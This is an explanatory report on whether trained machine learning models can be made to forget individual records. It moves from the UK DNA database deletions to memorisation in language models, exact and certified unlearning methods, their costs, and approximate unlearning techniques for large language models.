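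Laboratories destroyed 7,753,000 samples between December 2012 and May 2013. Deleting the right profiles was harder, because officials had to check each one against the person's arrest history. They started with profiles that had no link to a police record, then moved on to profiles of people with a single arrest, and finally those with several. The Home Office counted 1,766,000 deletions across the four phases (504,000, 632,000, 204,000 and 426,000). Of these, 480,000 were profiles of children, according to Brokenshire (2013), in *Protection of Freedoms Act implementation and National DNA Database annual report*.

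These figures are unusually precise, but outsiders had limited ways to check them. Skinner and Wienroth found little public detail about how the laboratories destroyed the samples. The Biometrics Commissioner, who oversaw the new rules, saw no reason to doubt the total, partly because nobody had much to gain by cheating. Storing a sample cost about 90 pence a year, and destroying it cost three pence. An AI developer may have the opposite incentive, since a trained model is valuable and retraining it is expensive.

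The commissioner was less confident about the profiles. Police computers could not apply the complicated rules reliably, and he acknowledged that the police had wrongly kept thousands of people's records and wrongly erased a smaller number. Skinner and Wienroth also describe "orphan" DNA that had officially disappeared but still existed.

The police seem to have lost little by deleting these profiles. The Home Office's *National DNA Database annual report* for the following year found no reduction in the number of matches. This may be partly because the police still compare the DNA of everyone they arrest with DNA from unsolved crimes before deleting it. They also keep the profiles of convicted adults indefinitely. A familial search could still lead the police to a man whose profile was among the 1,766,000 deleted if his convicted brother's profile stayed on the database.

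## What does a trained model keep of a single record?

British officials could count the DNA profiles they deleted because each profile was a separate entry in a database. A trained model has no separate entry for each person, and what it keeps of one record depends on the training method, what the other records contain, and when in training the record was used.

### Why subtraction fails

You can subtract one patient's reading from an average blood pressure because an average gives every value the same weight, whatever the order. A neural network learns through successive updates, so the order of the records matters. A toy model might have one parameter, w, which starts at 0. For each record x, training moves w to the midpoint between w and x. The records are 4, 2 and 6.

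| | Start | After 4 | After 2 | After 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three records | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Without the first | 0 | – | 1 | 3.5 |

The first record's influence is 4 − 3.5 = 0.5. Suppose an engineer knows from a log that this record moved w from 0 to 2, and tries to undo the move by subtracting 2 from the final value of 4. The result is 2, which is further from the correct value of 3.5 than the original 4 was.

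The mistake is to ignore the later updates, each of which halved what remained of the first update's shift, from 2 to 1 and then to 0.5. With such a simple rule, the engineer could work this out and subtract 0.5 instead. In a neural network, the shift might shrink, grow or change direction, because each later update depends in a complicated way on millions or billions of parameters.

*AI-Complex Algorithms and effective Data Protection Supervision*, an expert report by Shrishak, lists this as one of four reasons why deletion from models is hard. The EDPB commissioned the report, but the views in it are the author's own. The problem persists in federated learning, where people's devices train on their own data and send only updates to a central server. If a device sends a single update and then drops out, that update still affects every later version of the shared model.

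Shrishak's second reason is that nobody knows exactly how each data point changes the parameters of a deep network, and even estimating it takes a lot of computation. The remaining two reasons involve chance, since the training program picks records and their order at random, and the learning algorithm can reach many different solutions. So if an engineer trains one model with a woman's record and another without it, some of the differences between the models will have nothing to do with her record.

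### Measuring the effect of one passage

Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, got around this by holding the randomness fixed. They trained 32 small language models, each with 124 million parameters. Eight of them trained on ordinary web text. The other 24 repeated those runs with one change: at step 200 of 9,536, the researchers replaced one of the 256 pieces of text in that step with one containing a passage of 194 tokens. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

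The models learned the passage from this one exposure and then lost it, but their parameters did not return to where they would have been without it. The distance between a model and its unaltered twin reached 44.1% of the distance between models with different random seeds. The passage came when the updates were largest, so one later in training might have moved the parameters less.

Which model a developer ends up with depends partly on chance. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) points out that removing one example from a big dataset barely changes the range of models that training could produce. Ginart and colleagues' definition of deletion compares these ranges, so by that standard a typical record's influence may be tiny, even if it changed the course of one particular training run.

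### Influence, memorisation and generalisation

Speck and Shepard's passage influenced the model without lasting memorisation. A model has memorised a record if its parameters store the record well enough for the model to reproduce it closely. Generalisation means learning patterns that also apply to data the model has never seen. If a language model correctly answers a sum that was in its training data, it may have memorised the answer or learned to add.

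To tell these apart, researchers compare models that trained on a record with models that did not. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates a common definition of "counterfactual memorisation":

mem(x) = average accuracy on x of models trained with x − average accuracy on x of models trained without x.

*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) uses the example of a cat picture labelled "chair". Suppose 95% of the models trained on this picture classify it as a chair, and 1% of the models trained without it do. The score is the difference, 0.94. A correctly labelled picture of an ordinary cat would score close to 0, because the model learns the same thing from the other cat pictures.

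This score measures only a record's influence on the model's answer about that same record, so it can miss memorisation when the training data contains near-copies. Suppose a man's letter appears on ten websites. Removing one copy changes little, so each copy scores close to 0, but the model may still be able to recite the letter. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) found this pattern in a small language model. A developer who perfectly removes the influence of one copy may therefore not stop the model from reciting the letter.

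### How much language models memorise

The usual test for memorisation is to give a model the beginning of a training text and see whether it continues it word for word. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, did this with 200 books and 14 models whose parameters are public. Starting at every tenth character of each book, they gave the model 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as extracted if the probability was at least 0.1%. To reach 0.1%, a model has to give each of the 50 correct tokens a probability of about 87% on average.

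Most of the models had memorised little of most books. The main exception was Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters. It had memorised perhaps 0.6% of passages in the collection that the books came from, but nearly all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter book. Starting from "Mr. and Mrs. D", the researchers got it to regenerate almost the entire Harry Potter book. Yet they could extract less than 0.4% of the novel *Sandman Slim* from any of the models. A low average therefore doesn't mean that a model has memorised little of a particular author's book.

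Commercial systems also vary in how much text can be extracted from them. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) recovered about 95% of *1984* nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet but less than 4% from GPT-4.1.

A model can sometimes reproduce a training passage by guessing well, without having memorised it. To estimate how often, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, tested OLMo 2 32B, an open model, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries dated after its training data ended. When the model had to produce ten tokens, it got 7.54% of the training passages right and an estimated 1.84% of the unseen ones, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation was ordinary predictability. With 50 tokens the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, so a long match is much better evidence of memorisation.

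The same paper shows that a model can retain text that nobody can extract in practice. Llama 3.1 70B assigned passages covering 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* a higher probability than any original passage in a newer book by the same author. But only 12.3% of the novel is almost certain to appear within 100,000 attempts to generate it. The least likely passages had probabilities of around 10⁻²¹. At a thousand attempts per second, producing one of them would probably take longer than the age of the universe.

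A model can store only a limited amount of information. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. As the researchers added more strings, the amount stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could store about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7,000 gigabytes. If the model divided its capacity evenly across those tokens, a 1,000-token record would get about two bits, enough to answer two yes-or-no questions.

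The exact capacity is uncertain. The random-string experiment used models with at most 20 million parameters, and other methods give lower figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of about 2 bits per parameter for facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 with random labels. By any of these estimates, a large language model can memorise only a small part of its training data.

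### Which records survive

Repetition makes memorisation much more likely. When Morris and colleagues trained models on a large enough set of real text without duplicates, the extraction rate fell to about the rate for unseen text. Ordinary training data contain duplicates, which helps explain how a model can reproduce a famous novel.

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of repetition by inserting artificial biographies, book passages and other texts into training data, with each text randomly assigned to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. When given the rest of a biography that had appeared 16 times, a model with 8 billion parameters could pick the missing detail from a list almost every time. It did much worse when given only the person's name. It also remembered some kinds of detail better than others, so a model can keep only some of the facts in a document.

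When the researchers replaced the exact copies with paraphrases, the models could still supply personal details. A developer who searches only for identical copies of a biography could therefore miss texts from which the model can learn the same facts.

When a text appears in training also affects how strong a trace it leaves. The traces of texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training had faded by the end, while texts that appeared only in the last quarter left a stronger trace than texts spread over the whole run. In the toy model, the last record also counts for more than the first, making up half of the final value compared with an eighth.

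It is harder to say whether unusual records are more at risk. The mislabelled cat picture strongly affects the model's answer about that picture because the model can't learn the same thing from any other. But models can be more likely to memorise text word for word when it is predictable. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (Borkar, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) found that, in a dataset without duplicate passages, the memorised ones tended to be easy to compress. Three families of models trained on the same data memorised completely different passages.

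Models can still retain rare texts. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) compared memorised texts that appeared at most five times in the training data with ones that appeared more often. Updates from other data tended to overwrite the frequent texts, which seem to have needed repetition to last, but had little effect on the rare ones. The comparison covered only 32 texts of each kind per model, but it suggests that someone whose letter appeared online once can't assume the model has forgotten it.

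### A record's descendants

Correcting the main model may not be enough, because a record's effects can also survive in checkpoints, embeddings, fine-tuned versions, models trained on the main model's outputs, and copies of the parameters that other people have downloaded.

A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters that a developer saves during training. It may contain text that the finished model has lost. Wei and colleagues tracked this forgetting from one checkpoint to the next. So a developer who keeps old checkpoints may still hold a record that nobody could extract from the final model.

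An embedding, such as a face template, is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text or picture, often for a search engine. The operator can delete a woman's embedding if it has recorded which one is hers. But if her photograph helped train the model, it also slightly affected everyone else's embeddings. *Memory Undone* (Makovska, Fletcher and colleagues, 2026) notes that deletion has to reach copies, caches and derived data, although engineers designed most data systems to accumulate information.

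Fine-tuning a model on new data doesn't reliably erase the old data. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared Comma, an open English-language model, with a version that other developers had trained further, mostly on Danish text. Both models were given the openings of passages from Comma's training data. Comma reproduced at least 50 consecutive tokens from that data in 13.6% of its outputs, and the further-trained version did so in 11.4%. A third of the additional training text came from Comma's original training collection, which probably slowed the forgetting.

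Developers also use distillation, which trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned a teacher on a million passages, then trained a student on the same passages using the teacher's probabilities for each token. The student memorised 0.07% of the passages, compared with 0.17% for an ordinary model of the same size trained without a teacher. The teacher had memorised 1,955 passages that the ordinary model had not, and the student memorised only 18 of those. Students trained on text generated by the teacher, rather than on its probabilities, inherited 2.7 times as many.

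That experiment can't show what happens to a record that only the teacher has seen, because the student trained on the same passages. *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) tested this with artificial data and found that students could learn some of the teacher's memorised data that was withheld from them, through the probabilities the teacher gave to different answers.

Checking a teacher model's outputs for someone's name might not stop that person's data from leaking to a student model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) studies how a teacher can pass on a bias through data that seem unrelated to it. This shows that a student can learn something a reader of its training data would not notice, although a bias is not a personal record.

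A developer can't control a model's parameters once people have downloaded them. People downloaded Llama 3.1 70B from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, 105,029 times in May 2025. In their study of books, Cooper and colleagues conservatively assumed a million downloads since the model's release. Meta could publish a new version without the Harry Potter book, but it can't change the copies on other people's computers or the models built from those copies.

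## Which methods can prove that a record's influence is gone?

If a developer still controls a copy of a model, it can delete the record and retrain that copy from scratch. Any method that uses less computation than retraining needs a proof, because the parameters alone don't show whether the record still has an influence. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) point out in *Machine Unlearning* that training on the same data can produce different parameters, and that models with identical parameters can come from different data. A proof of unlearning therefore shows what a procedure will produce if the developer follows it correctly.

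### Exact unlearning

Let D be the training data and Z the forget set, meaning the records to remove. What remains, D∖Z, is the retain set. Let A be the training procedure and U the unlearning procedure. Unlearning is exact if, for every D and Z,

U(A(D), D, Z) has the same probability distribution as A(D∖Z).

Exact unlearning extends Ginart and colleagues' definition of deletion to several records at once. Suppose 30% of a bank's training runs without a customer's record would produce a model that rejects a certain loan application. Exact unlearning must then also have a 30% chance of producing a model that rejects it. The probabilities must match for every other property of the model too.

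Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang introduced the idea of machine unlearning in 2015. According to *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024), they put a layer of sums between the training data and the learning algorithm, so that deleting a record only requires updating a few sums. This works for calculating an average blood pressure, for example. Bourtoule and colleagues explain that it doesn't work for training a neural network, because all the sums have to be chosen in advance, while each training step depends on the ones before it.

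In 2019 Ginart and colleagues found that rounding the model was another way to speed up deletion. They studied k-means, a method that sorts records into k groups and represents each group by its average. Suppose a group of 1,000 patients has an average blood pressure of 140.2, which the program rounds to 140. Removing a patient whose blood pressure is 190 would lower the average to about 140.15, which still rounds to 140, so the model doesn't need to change. If the average had been 140.52, removing that patient would have changed the rounded value from 141 to 140, and the program would have had to retrain from scratch. Most deletions don't change the rounded value. Across six datasets, the paper's two methods made deletion more than 100 times faster on average.

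### Training in shards

Bourtoule and colleagues wanted exact unlearning for neural networks too. Their method, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), limits in advance how far a record's influence can spread:

1. The developer randomly divides the dataset into equal parts, called shards.
2. The developer trains a separate model on each shard, and these models exchange no information.
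3. Within each shard, training proceeds in slices. The program trains on the first slice and saves a checkpoint, then trains on the first two slices and saves another, and so on.
4. To answer a question, all the models vote.

When a woman withdraws her record, the developer finds the shard that contains it, deletes the record, loads the last checkpoint from before the model trained on the slice that held it, and retrains from there. The other models never trained on her record, so they can stay as they are.

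With 20 shards, one request means retraining on at most a twentieth of the data. If the developer saves up requests and handles them together, some will fall in the same shard, but most of the advantage soon disappears. The expected number of shards that K random requests touch is S × (1 − (1 − 1/S)ᴷ), where S is the number of shards. For S = 20:

| Requests handled together | Shards to retrain, on average | Share of the data |
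|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 23% |
| 20 | 12.8 | 64% |
| 60 | 19.1 | 95% |

This is why Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding stops saving time at about three requests per shard. Slicing helps less. Even with many slices, it cuts the work for a single request by at most a third on average, because the later rounds of training use the most data and the developer nearly always has to repeat them.

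How much accuracy SISA loses depends on the task. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, it handled 8 deletion requests on a dataset of shopping records 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and 18 requests on pictures of house numbers 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million pictures in 1,000 categories, SISA handled 39 requests only 1.36 times as fast. The share of pictures whose correct category was among the model's five best guesses fell by 19.45 percentage points.

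The ImageNet result is unsurprising, since each of the 20 models trained on only about 64 pictures per category. *From Adaptive Query Release to Machine Unlearning* (2023) notes that SISA has no theoretical guarantee of accuracy even in simple settings.

Bourtoule and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by starting each model from one already trained on public pictures. In a test with ten shards and 100 categories, the remaining drop in top-five accuracy (how often the right category is among the model's five best guesses) was under one percentage point. But the proof then covers only the later training. It doesn't show that a public picture's influence is gone, because that picture influenced the starting point of every shard's model.

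SISA's guarantee of exact deletion also assumes that requests don't depend on the models the developer has released, as *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out. If people ask for deletion only after a chatbot recites their letters, their requests depend on the random choices made in training, and some results of those choices remain in the models the developer keeps. The paper proposes a modified version of SISA for such requests.

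### Certified unlearning

Certified unlearning requires only that the result be statistically close to retraining. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, defined this for a single record, and the definition extends naturally to a forget set. For every set T of possible models,

P(U(A(D), D, Z) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D∖Z) ∈ T) + δ,

and the same must hold with the two probabilities swapped. The number ε (epsilon) limits how much more or less likely any outcome can be after unlearning than after retraining. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases in which that limit fails.

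Suppose δ is 0 and ε is 1, so e^ε is about 2.72. If retraining would produce a certain kind of model 10% of the time, unlearning must produce it between 3.7% and 27.2% of the time. Suppose also that someone who examines the finished model starts with even odds on whether the developer unlearned the record or never had it. At ε = 1, that person can become at most 73% sure of the answer. At ε = 0.1 the maximum is 52.5%, and at ε = 10 it is 99.995%, so a certificate with a large ε provides almost no guarantee.

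Bourtoule and colleagues rejected this kind of guarantee because the record may keep a small influence, and they thought a person who withdraws is entitled to have none left. That is a fair reading of what people ask for, but at ε = 0.1 hardly anyone could tell the resulting model from one trained without the record. The objection therefore matters much more for certificates with a larger ε.

A model's parameters can be numerically close to those of a model retrained without a record and still reveal that the record was used. Guo and colleagues describe a model in which each record affects its own separate parameter, which would be exactly zero without that record. If unlearning reduces the parameter to 0.001, the model is very close to the retrained one, but anyone who looks at the parameter can tell that the record was there. A certified method therefore adds random noise to mask such small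 differences.

In 2021 Sekhari, Acharya, Kamath and Suresh changed what the unlearned model is compared with. Regehr, Kamath and Lowy (2026), in *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses*, use a version of their definition:

U(A(D), D, Z) must be (ε, δ)-close to U(A(D∖Z), D∖Z, ∅).

On the right, the developer trains without the records and then runs the unlearning procedure with nothing to delete. The procedure can therefore add noise in both cases, even if training involves no randomness.

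Sekhari and colleagues also asked how many records a developer can delete before the model becomes too inaccurate on new data, a number they called the deletion capacity. A guarantee of closeness means little without some requirement for accuracy. Mu and Klabjan (2024) observe in *Rewind-to-Delete* that a developer could satisfy the definition with a useless model by always choosing its parameters at random, whether or not the training data included the deleted records.

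### The Newton step

Guo and colleagues' method estimates the parameters that retraining would have produced and changes the model's parameters to match in one step. Suppose a model has one parameter, w, and is trained on four records with the values 4, 2, 6 and 8. Training minimises the squared loss, the sum of (w − x)² over the record values x, so w is their average, 5. The person whose value is 8 then withdraws.

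On the remaining records, the loss is (w − 4)² + (w − 2)² + (w − 6)². At w = 5 its slope is 2 × (1 + 3 − 1) = 6, so the loss would be lower to the left. Its curvature, which is the rate at which the slope changes, is 2 × 3 = 6. A Newton step divides the slope by the curvature and subtracts the result:

5 − 6/6 = 4.

This is exactly the average of 4, 2 and 6. One step is enough because a squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, so the slope and curvature at one point determine where the minimum is.

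With other losses, the curvature changes with w. Suppose the same model minimises the sum of (w − x)⁴. By symmetry, training on all four records again gives 5, and retraining without the 8 gives 4. At w = 5, the slope on the remaining records is 108 and the curvature is 132, so the Newton step gives 5 − 108/132 ≈ 4.18 instead of 4.

The leftover 0.18 keeps the result shifted towards the deleted record. Someone who knows the other three values can work out that retraining would have given 4, so the developer must once have had a larger value. Guo and colleagues hide the leftover by adding a random term to the loss during the original training. This shifts the minimum by an unknown amount, so a small error in the Newton step could equally well be part of that shift. The noise has to be large compared with the error. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, their formula sets the noise's standard deviation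 at about 4.4 times the largest possible leftover slope.

The developer therefore has to plan for deletion before training. The number of removals is also limited, because each one leaves another error. The program adds up the maximum sizes of these errors, and when the total becomes too large for the noise to hide, the developer must retrain from scratch with fresh noise.

More noise allows more removals but makes the model less accurate. In one experiment by Guo and colleagues, a model trained to recognise types of scene could handle more than 10,000 removals before it needed retraining, but its accuracy fell from 88.6% to 83.3%. Each removal took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds for training. Removing unusual records used up more of the budget. In a model trained to tell handwritten 3s from 8s, oddly shaped digits were the hardest to remove.

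In the scene experiment, the certificate covered only the last layer. The rest was a neural network that other researchers had trained on a billion Instagram pictures and then on ImageNet. Guo and colleagues treated those pictures as public data that nobody would ask to remove. As with SISA's public starting point, the proof does not protect the people in them.

The method also needs a lot of memory for large models. For a model with many parameters, the curvature is a table called the Hessian, which has a row and a column for every parameter. A model with a million parameters needs a table of a trillion numbers, or about four terabytes at four bytes each. The language model with 8 billion parameters in the previous section would need a table of 64 billion billion numbers.

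The Newton step is also less accurate for large models. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) found that when a model has many parameters compared with the number of records, one step is not enough even for a single deletion. The noise needed to hide the error would also damage what the model learned from the other records. Two steps need far less noise. In the toy model with fourth powers, a second step moves w from 4.18 to 4.0015.

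### Beyond bowl-shaped losses

The strongest proofs apply to convex models, whose loss is shaped like a bowl. If the bowl has a single lowest point, retraining always leads there, so it is possible to calculate how far the current model is from that point. Logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no predictions, can be trained with such a loss. The theory for convex models is still developing. *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026) proves that a Newton-type method converges quickly even if deletion moves the best model a long way, but the proof still assumes a form of convexity.

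A neural network's loss has many valleys, and training without a given record could end in a different one. At some points the curvature is zero or negative, and a Newton step there can go much too far or in the wrong direction. *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a common remedy from earlier work, which is to add a positive constant to the curvature so that the step stays short and points downhill.

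Mu and Klabjan's Rewind-to-Delete avoids the Hessian. The developer trains the network for T steps, saving a checkpoint K steps before the end, and adds noise to the final parameters. After a deletion request, they go back to the checkpoint, train for K steps on the retain set alone, and add noise again. The checkpoint already contains some influence from the deleted records, so the noise has to hide whatever remains after the retraining.

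If the developer did not save a checkpoint, it can calculate one by running the training steps backwards, but this requires the original data, including the records to be deleted.

For a small forget set, the noise that the proof requires is roughly proportional to

(m / nε) × (aᵀ − aᴷ),

where m is the number of deleted records, n is the size of the dataset, and a is the most by which one training step can magnify a difference between two runs. If K equals T, the method is simply full retraining and needs no noise. If K is smaller, the result depends heavily on a. Suppose a is 1.01 and training takes 1,000 steps. Repeating the last 500 steps reduces the noise by less than 1%, and the developer would have to repeat about 930 to halve it. Real differences may grow much more slowly than this worst case, but the proof has to allow for it.

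Mu and Klabjan tested the method on two small networks. One used patients' intake records to predict whether they would stay in hospital for more than a week, and the other classified celebrities' faces as male or female. They removed all the data on 1% to 2% of the people. They measured accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The hospital model did as well as a retrained one. The face model scored 0.953 after repeating 74% of its training, compared with 0.984 for full retraining.

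These scores come from a comparison that gave every certified method the same fixed amount of noise, not the amount its proof requires for a chosen ε. The proof also assumes that each training step uses the whole dataset, but the face experiment used 512 pictures at a time. So the experiments suggest that the method can work, but they don't show how accurate a network would be with a strong certificate.

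No method yet offers a practical proof of unlearning for the largest models. The survey *SoK* (May 2026) still described the difficulty of certifying unlearning without convexity as a barrier to using certified methods on large deep models.

### Can a certified method be more accurate than retraining?

Retraining throws away whatever the deleted records taught the model, so a method that keeps a trace of them might be more accurate. Regehr and colleagues worked out how much accuracy this could gain for strongly convex losses, the kind shaped like a bowl that is curved in every direction. They measured the extra error on new data, compared with the best possible model. Leaving aside constants that depend on the shape of the loss, the smallest extra error that any method can guarantee is

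1/n + (m/n)² × e^(−2ε/(d + 2)),

where n is the number of records, m is the largest number of deletions allowed and d is the number of parameters. The first term comes from having limited data and exists even without deletion. The second is the price of unlearning. For retraining, the price is (m/n)².

With a million records and 100 deletions, the first term is one in a million and the extra error from retraining is one in 100 million. With 10,000 deletions, that extra error rises to one in 10,000, a hundred times the first term. Another method can do substantially better only if ε is much larger than d. For a model with a million parameters, ε would have to be in the millions, which would make the certificate meaningless. Any certified method with a useful guarantee can therefore save computation but can't reliably beat retraining on accuracy.

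The number of parameters matters in another way if the developer relies on differential privacy, a way of training that limits in advance how much any one record can change the model. Differential privacy gives a certificate without any later deletion step, but *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (2024) points out that the number of records a developer can delete this way falls as the number of parameters grows. The paper proposed a method that avoids this problem. Regehr and colleagues later found a mistake in the method's accuracy analysis, but their corrected bound still doesn't get worse with more parameters.

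Another approach is to require a weaker guarantee. *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* (Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan, 2025) argues that the usual definition of unlearning protects against an unrealistically powerful attacker, who knows everyone else's data. It proposes protecting only against an attacker who can obtain what the system still stores. A system that stores fewer records then exposes less to that attacker and can delete faster.

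### Deleting with only the record and the model

SISA, the Newton step and Rewind-to-Delete all use the retain set after a request arrives, but a developer may no longer have it. For example, a hospital might have deleted its patient files after training, which is normally good for privacy.

Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) proved in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* that the model and the forget set are not always enough for unlearning. In one of their examples, a model sets its threshold at the lowest value with a positive label. Suppose two clinics each train such a model to decide which blood pressures need treatment. The first clinic's treated patients had pressures of 140, 150 and 190, and the second's had 140, 180 and 190. Both models have a threshold of 140.

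The patient at 140 leaves each clinic. Retraining would raise the first threshold to 150 and the second to 180. But an unlearning program that receives only the model and the deleted record gets the same input from both clinics, a threshold of 140 and a record of 140, so it can't give the right answer for both. Radić and colleagues show that the problem also affects medians and support vector machines, which separate two groups with the widest possible gap. For a standard support vector machine, no useful forget-only method can guarantee any fixed ε for all datasets, even for one deletion.

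A developer could avoid the problem by having the model store more about its training data, or in the extreme case, the entire dataset. Radić and colleagues calculated how much a model has to store to support forget-only deletion. For the threshold model, supporting up to m deletions can require storing on the order of m times as much information about the data as ordinary training keeps. But storing more information about people also makes the model more dangerous if someone steals it.

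The result doesn't rule out forget-only unlearning for every kind of model. Bermudez, Perlaza and Esnaola (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Gibbs Supervised Learning Algorithms*, found an exact method for algorithms that produce a probability for every possible setting of the parameters. In these algorithms, the probability of a setting θ is proportional to

q(θ) × e^(−(loss on forget set + loss on retain set) / c),

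where q(θ) is a starting weight and c is a constant. Multiplying this by e^(loss on forget set / c) cancels the forget set's part and leaves the right weights for the retain set. The trick works because the probabilities for all settings together preserve a great deal of information about the retained data. An ordinary developer has only one setting of the parameters, so there is nothing to reweight.

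One compromise is to keep a small sample of the retained data. *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality* (Xie, Zhang and Li, 2026) uses such a sample to estimate the curvature for a Newton-like correction, and proves that for squared loss no method with the same information can do substantially better. But the paper aims to correct errors caused by bad data and doesn't require the corrected model to be indistinguishable from a retrained one, so its proof doesn't certify that someone's influence is gone.

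### Models trained in stages

Developers usually train a language model in stages, for example on general web text, then on instructions, then on examples of safe behaviour. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) studied whether unlearning can match retraining for models trained this way. They fine-tuned copies of the same model on four datasets in different orders, then applied the same unlearning methods to each copy, using only the forget set. The simplest method was gradient ascent, which reverses the usual training step so that the model gets worse at reproducing the forget set.

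The results depended on the order of the training data. The forget set was safety training, including refusals such as "Sorry, I can not assist you". In a one-billion-parameter Llama model, gradient ascent reduced the average log-probability of refusals by only 0.18 if the safety data had come last, but by between 5.3 and 7.9 if it had come earlier. The damage to the models' ability to solve maths problems also varied by more than 20 percentage points.

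Yu and colleagues proved that, for a simple linear model, the gap between two such copies eventually grows exponentially as gradient ascent continues. At most one of them can then match a given retrained model.

This is strong evidence against methods that ignore how a model was trained, but multi-stage training doesn't make exact unlearning impossible. Yu and colleagues' proof excludes methods that use retained data or prepare for deletion during training. It also compares both copies with a single retrained model, although a developer who retrained each copy in its original order would generally get two different models. A developer with good training records can go back to the checkpoint before the stage in which the deleted data first appeared, remove the data, and repeat the later stages in the same order, as slicing does in SISA. This saves a lot of computation if the data first appeared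 in the last stage, but the developer has to retrain from the beginning if it appeared in the first.

### What retraining costs per request

Whether these methods are worthwhile depends on how much time and money it takes to retrain the model and how many people withdraw their data. Guo and colleagues' smallest model took 15.6 seconds to train, so its owner could retrain it every night without a special method. GPT-4 reportedly cost more than $100 million to train, so retraining it once a month at that price would cost at least $1.2 billion a year. With 1,000 requests a month, that would be about $100,000 per person.

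Bourtoule and colleagues argue that deletion requests are rare, citing research based on Google's experience with the right to be forgotten that suggests about one request per million records. In their experiments, sharding saved time as long as requests stayed below 0.075% of the dataset, and slicing saved time as long as they stayed below 0.003%. One request per million records, or 0.0001%, would be well below both limits.

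Other organisations have had far more requests. About 0.4% of UK Biobank's volunteers had withdrawn completely by spring 2026. After its data appeared for sale, 276 people asked to leave. If their records were spread at random across 20 shards, a developer who handled the requests together would almost certainly have to retrain every shard. At 23andMe, 15% of customers asked for deletion around the time of its bankruptcy. Sharding helps least when demand for deletion rises suddenly, as it can after a scandal.

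Sharding would also work poorly for a large language model, because each of the 20 models would learn from only a twentieth of the text and the developer would have to run all 20 to answer each question. Yu and colleagues consider it too expensive for today's language models to revisit even a small fraction of the retained data. Most practical methods for these models therefore work mainly from the forget set, and they rely on tests rather than proofs to show that a record's influence is gone.

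## Do the cheaper methods for language models remove information or hide it?

Approximate unlearning for a language model usually involves a short round of extra training. Tests suggest that most of these methods hide information more than they remove it, although some of the tests are weaker evidence than they seem.

An early attempt came in 2023, when Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich published *Who's Harry Potter?* They estimated how a language model would answer if it had never trained on anything about Harry Potter, then trained the model to answer that way. Other researchers later got the information back out, in some cases simply by changing the format of the questions, according to Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*

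### Training in reverse

Training a language model on a passage adjusts its parameters to lower the loss, −log(p), where p is the probability the model gives the passage. Gradient ascent, which Yu and colleagues used, instead raises the loss on the forget set.

The loss has no maximum, so gradient ascent has no natural place to stop. Each tenfold cut in a passage's probability, whether from 1% to 0.1% or from 0.1% to 0.01%, raises the loss by the same amount. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* that such aggressive updates can seriously damage the model's other abilities.

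Gradient difference limits the damage by training on retained data at the same time. Deeb and Roger give its loss as

Loss = −(loss on forget set) + α × (loss on retain set),

where α is a number the developer chooses. If α is 0, this is plain gradient ascent.

The one-parameter model from the previous section shows how this differs from retraining. Its records were 4, 2, 6 and 8, its parameter w was their average, 5, and retraining without the 8 gave 4. With α at 1, gradient difference minimises

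−(w − 8)² + (w − 4)² + (w − 2)² + (w − 6)²,

which is lowest at w = 2. The method pushes w away from the deleted record and straight past the right value, so the result is further from 4 than the original 5 was. With α at 10, it gives 3.86. Higher values of α get closer still, but by then the program is doing little except training on the retain set, which is the expensive step the developer wanted to avoid.

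Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is more stable than gradient ascent because its push against a passage weakens as the passage becomes less likely. Let r be the passage's current probability divided by its probability in a frozen copy of the model from before unlearning. In a simple version of NPO, the push is 2r/(1 + r) times as strong as in gradient ascent. It starts at full strength, when r is 1, and falls to about 2% of that once the passage is 100 times less likely. SimNPO is a simplified variant, and AltPO also rewards plausible alternative answers so that the model doesn't produce gibberish.

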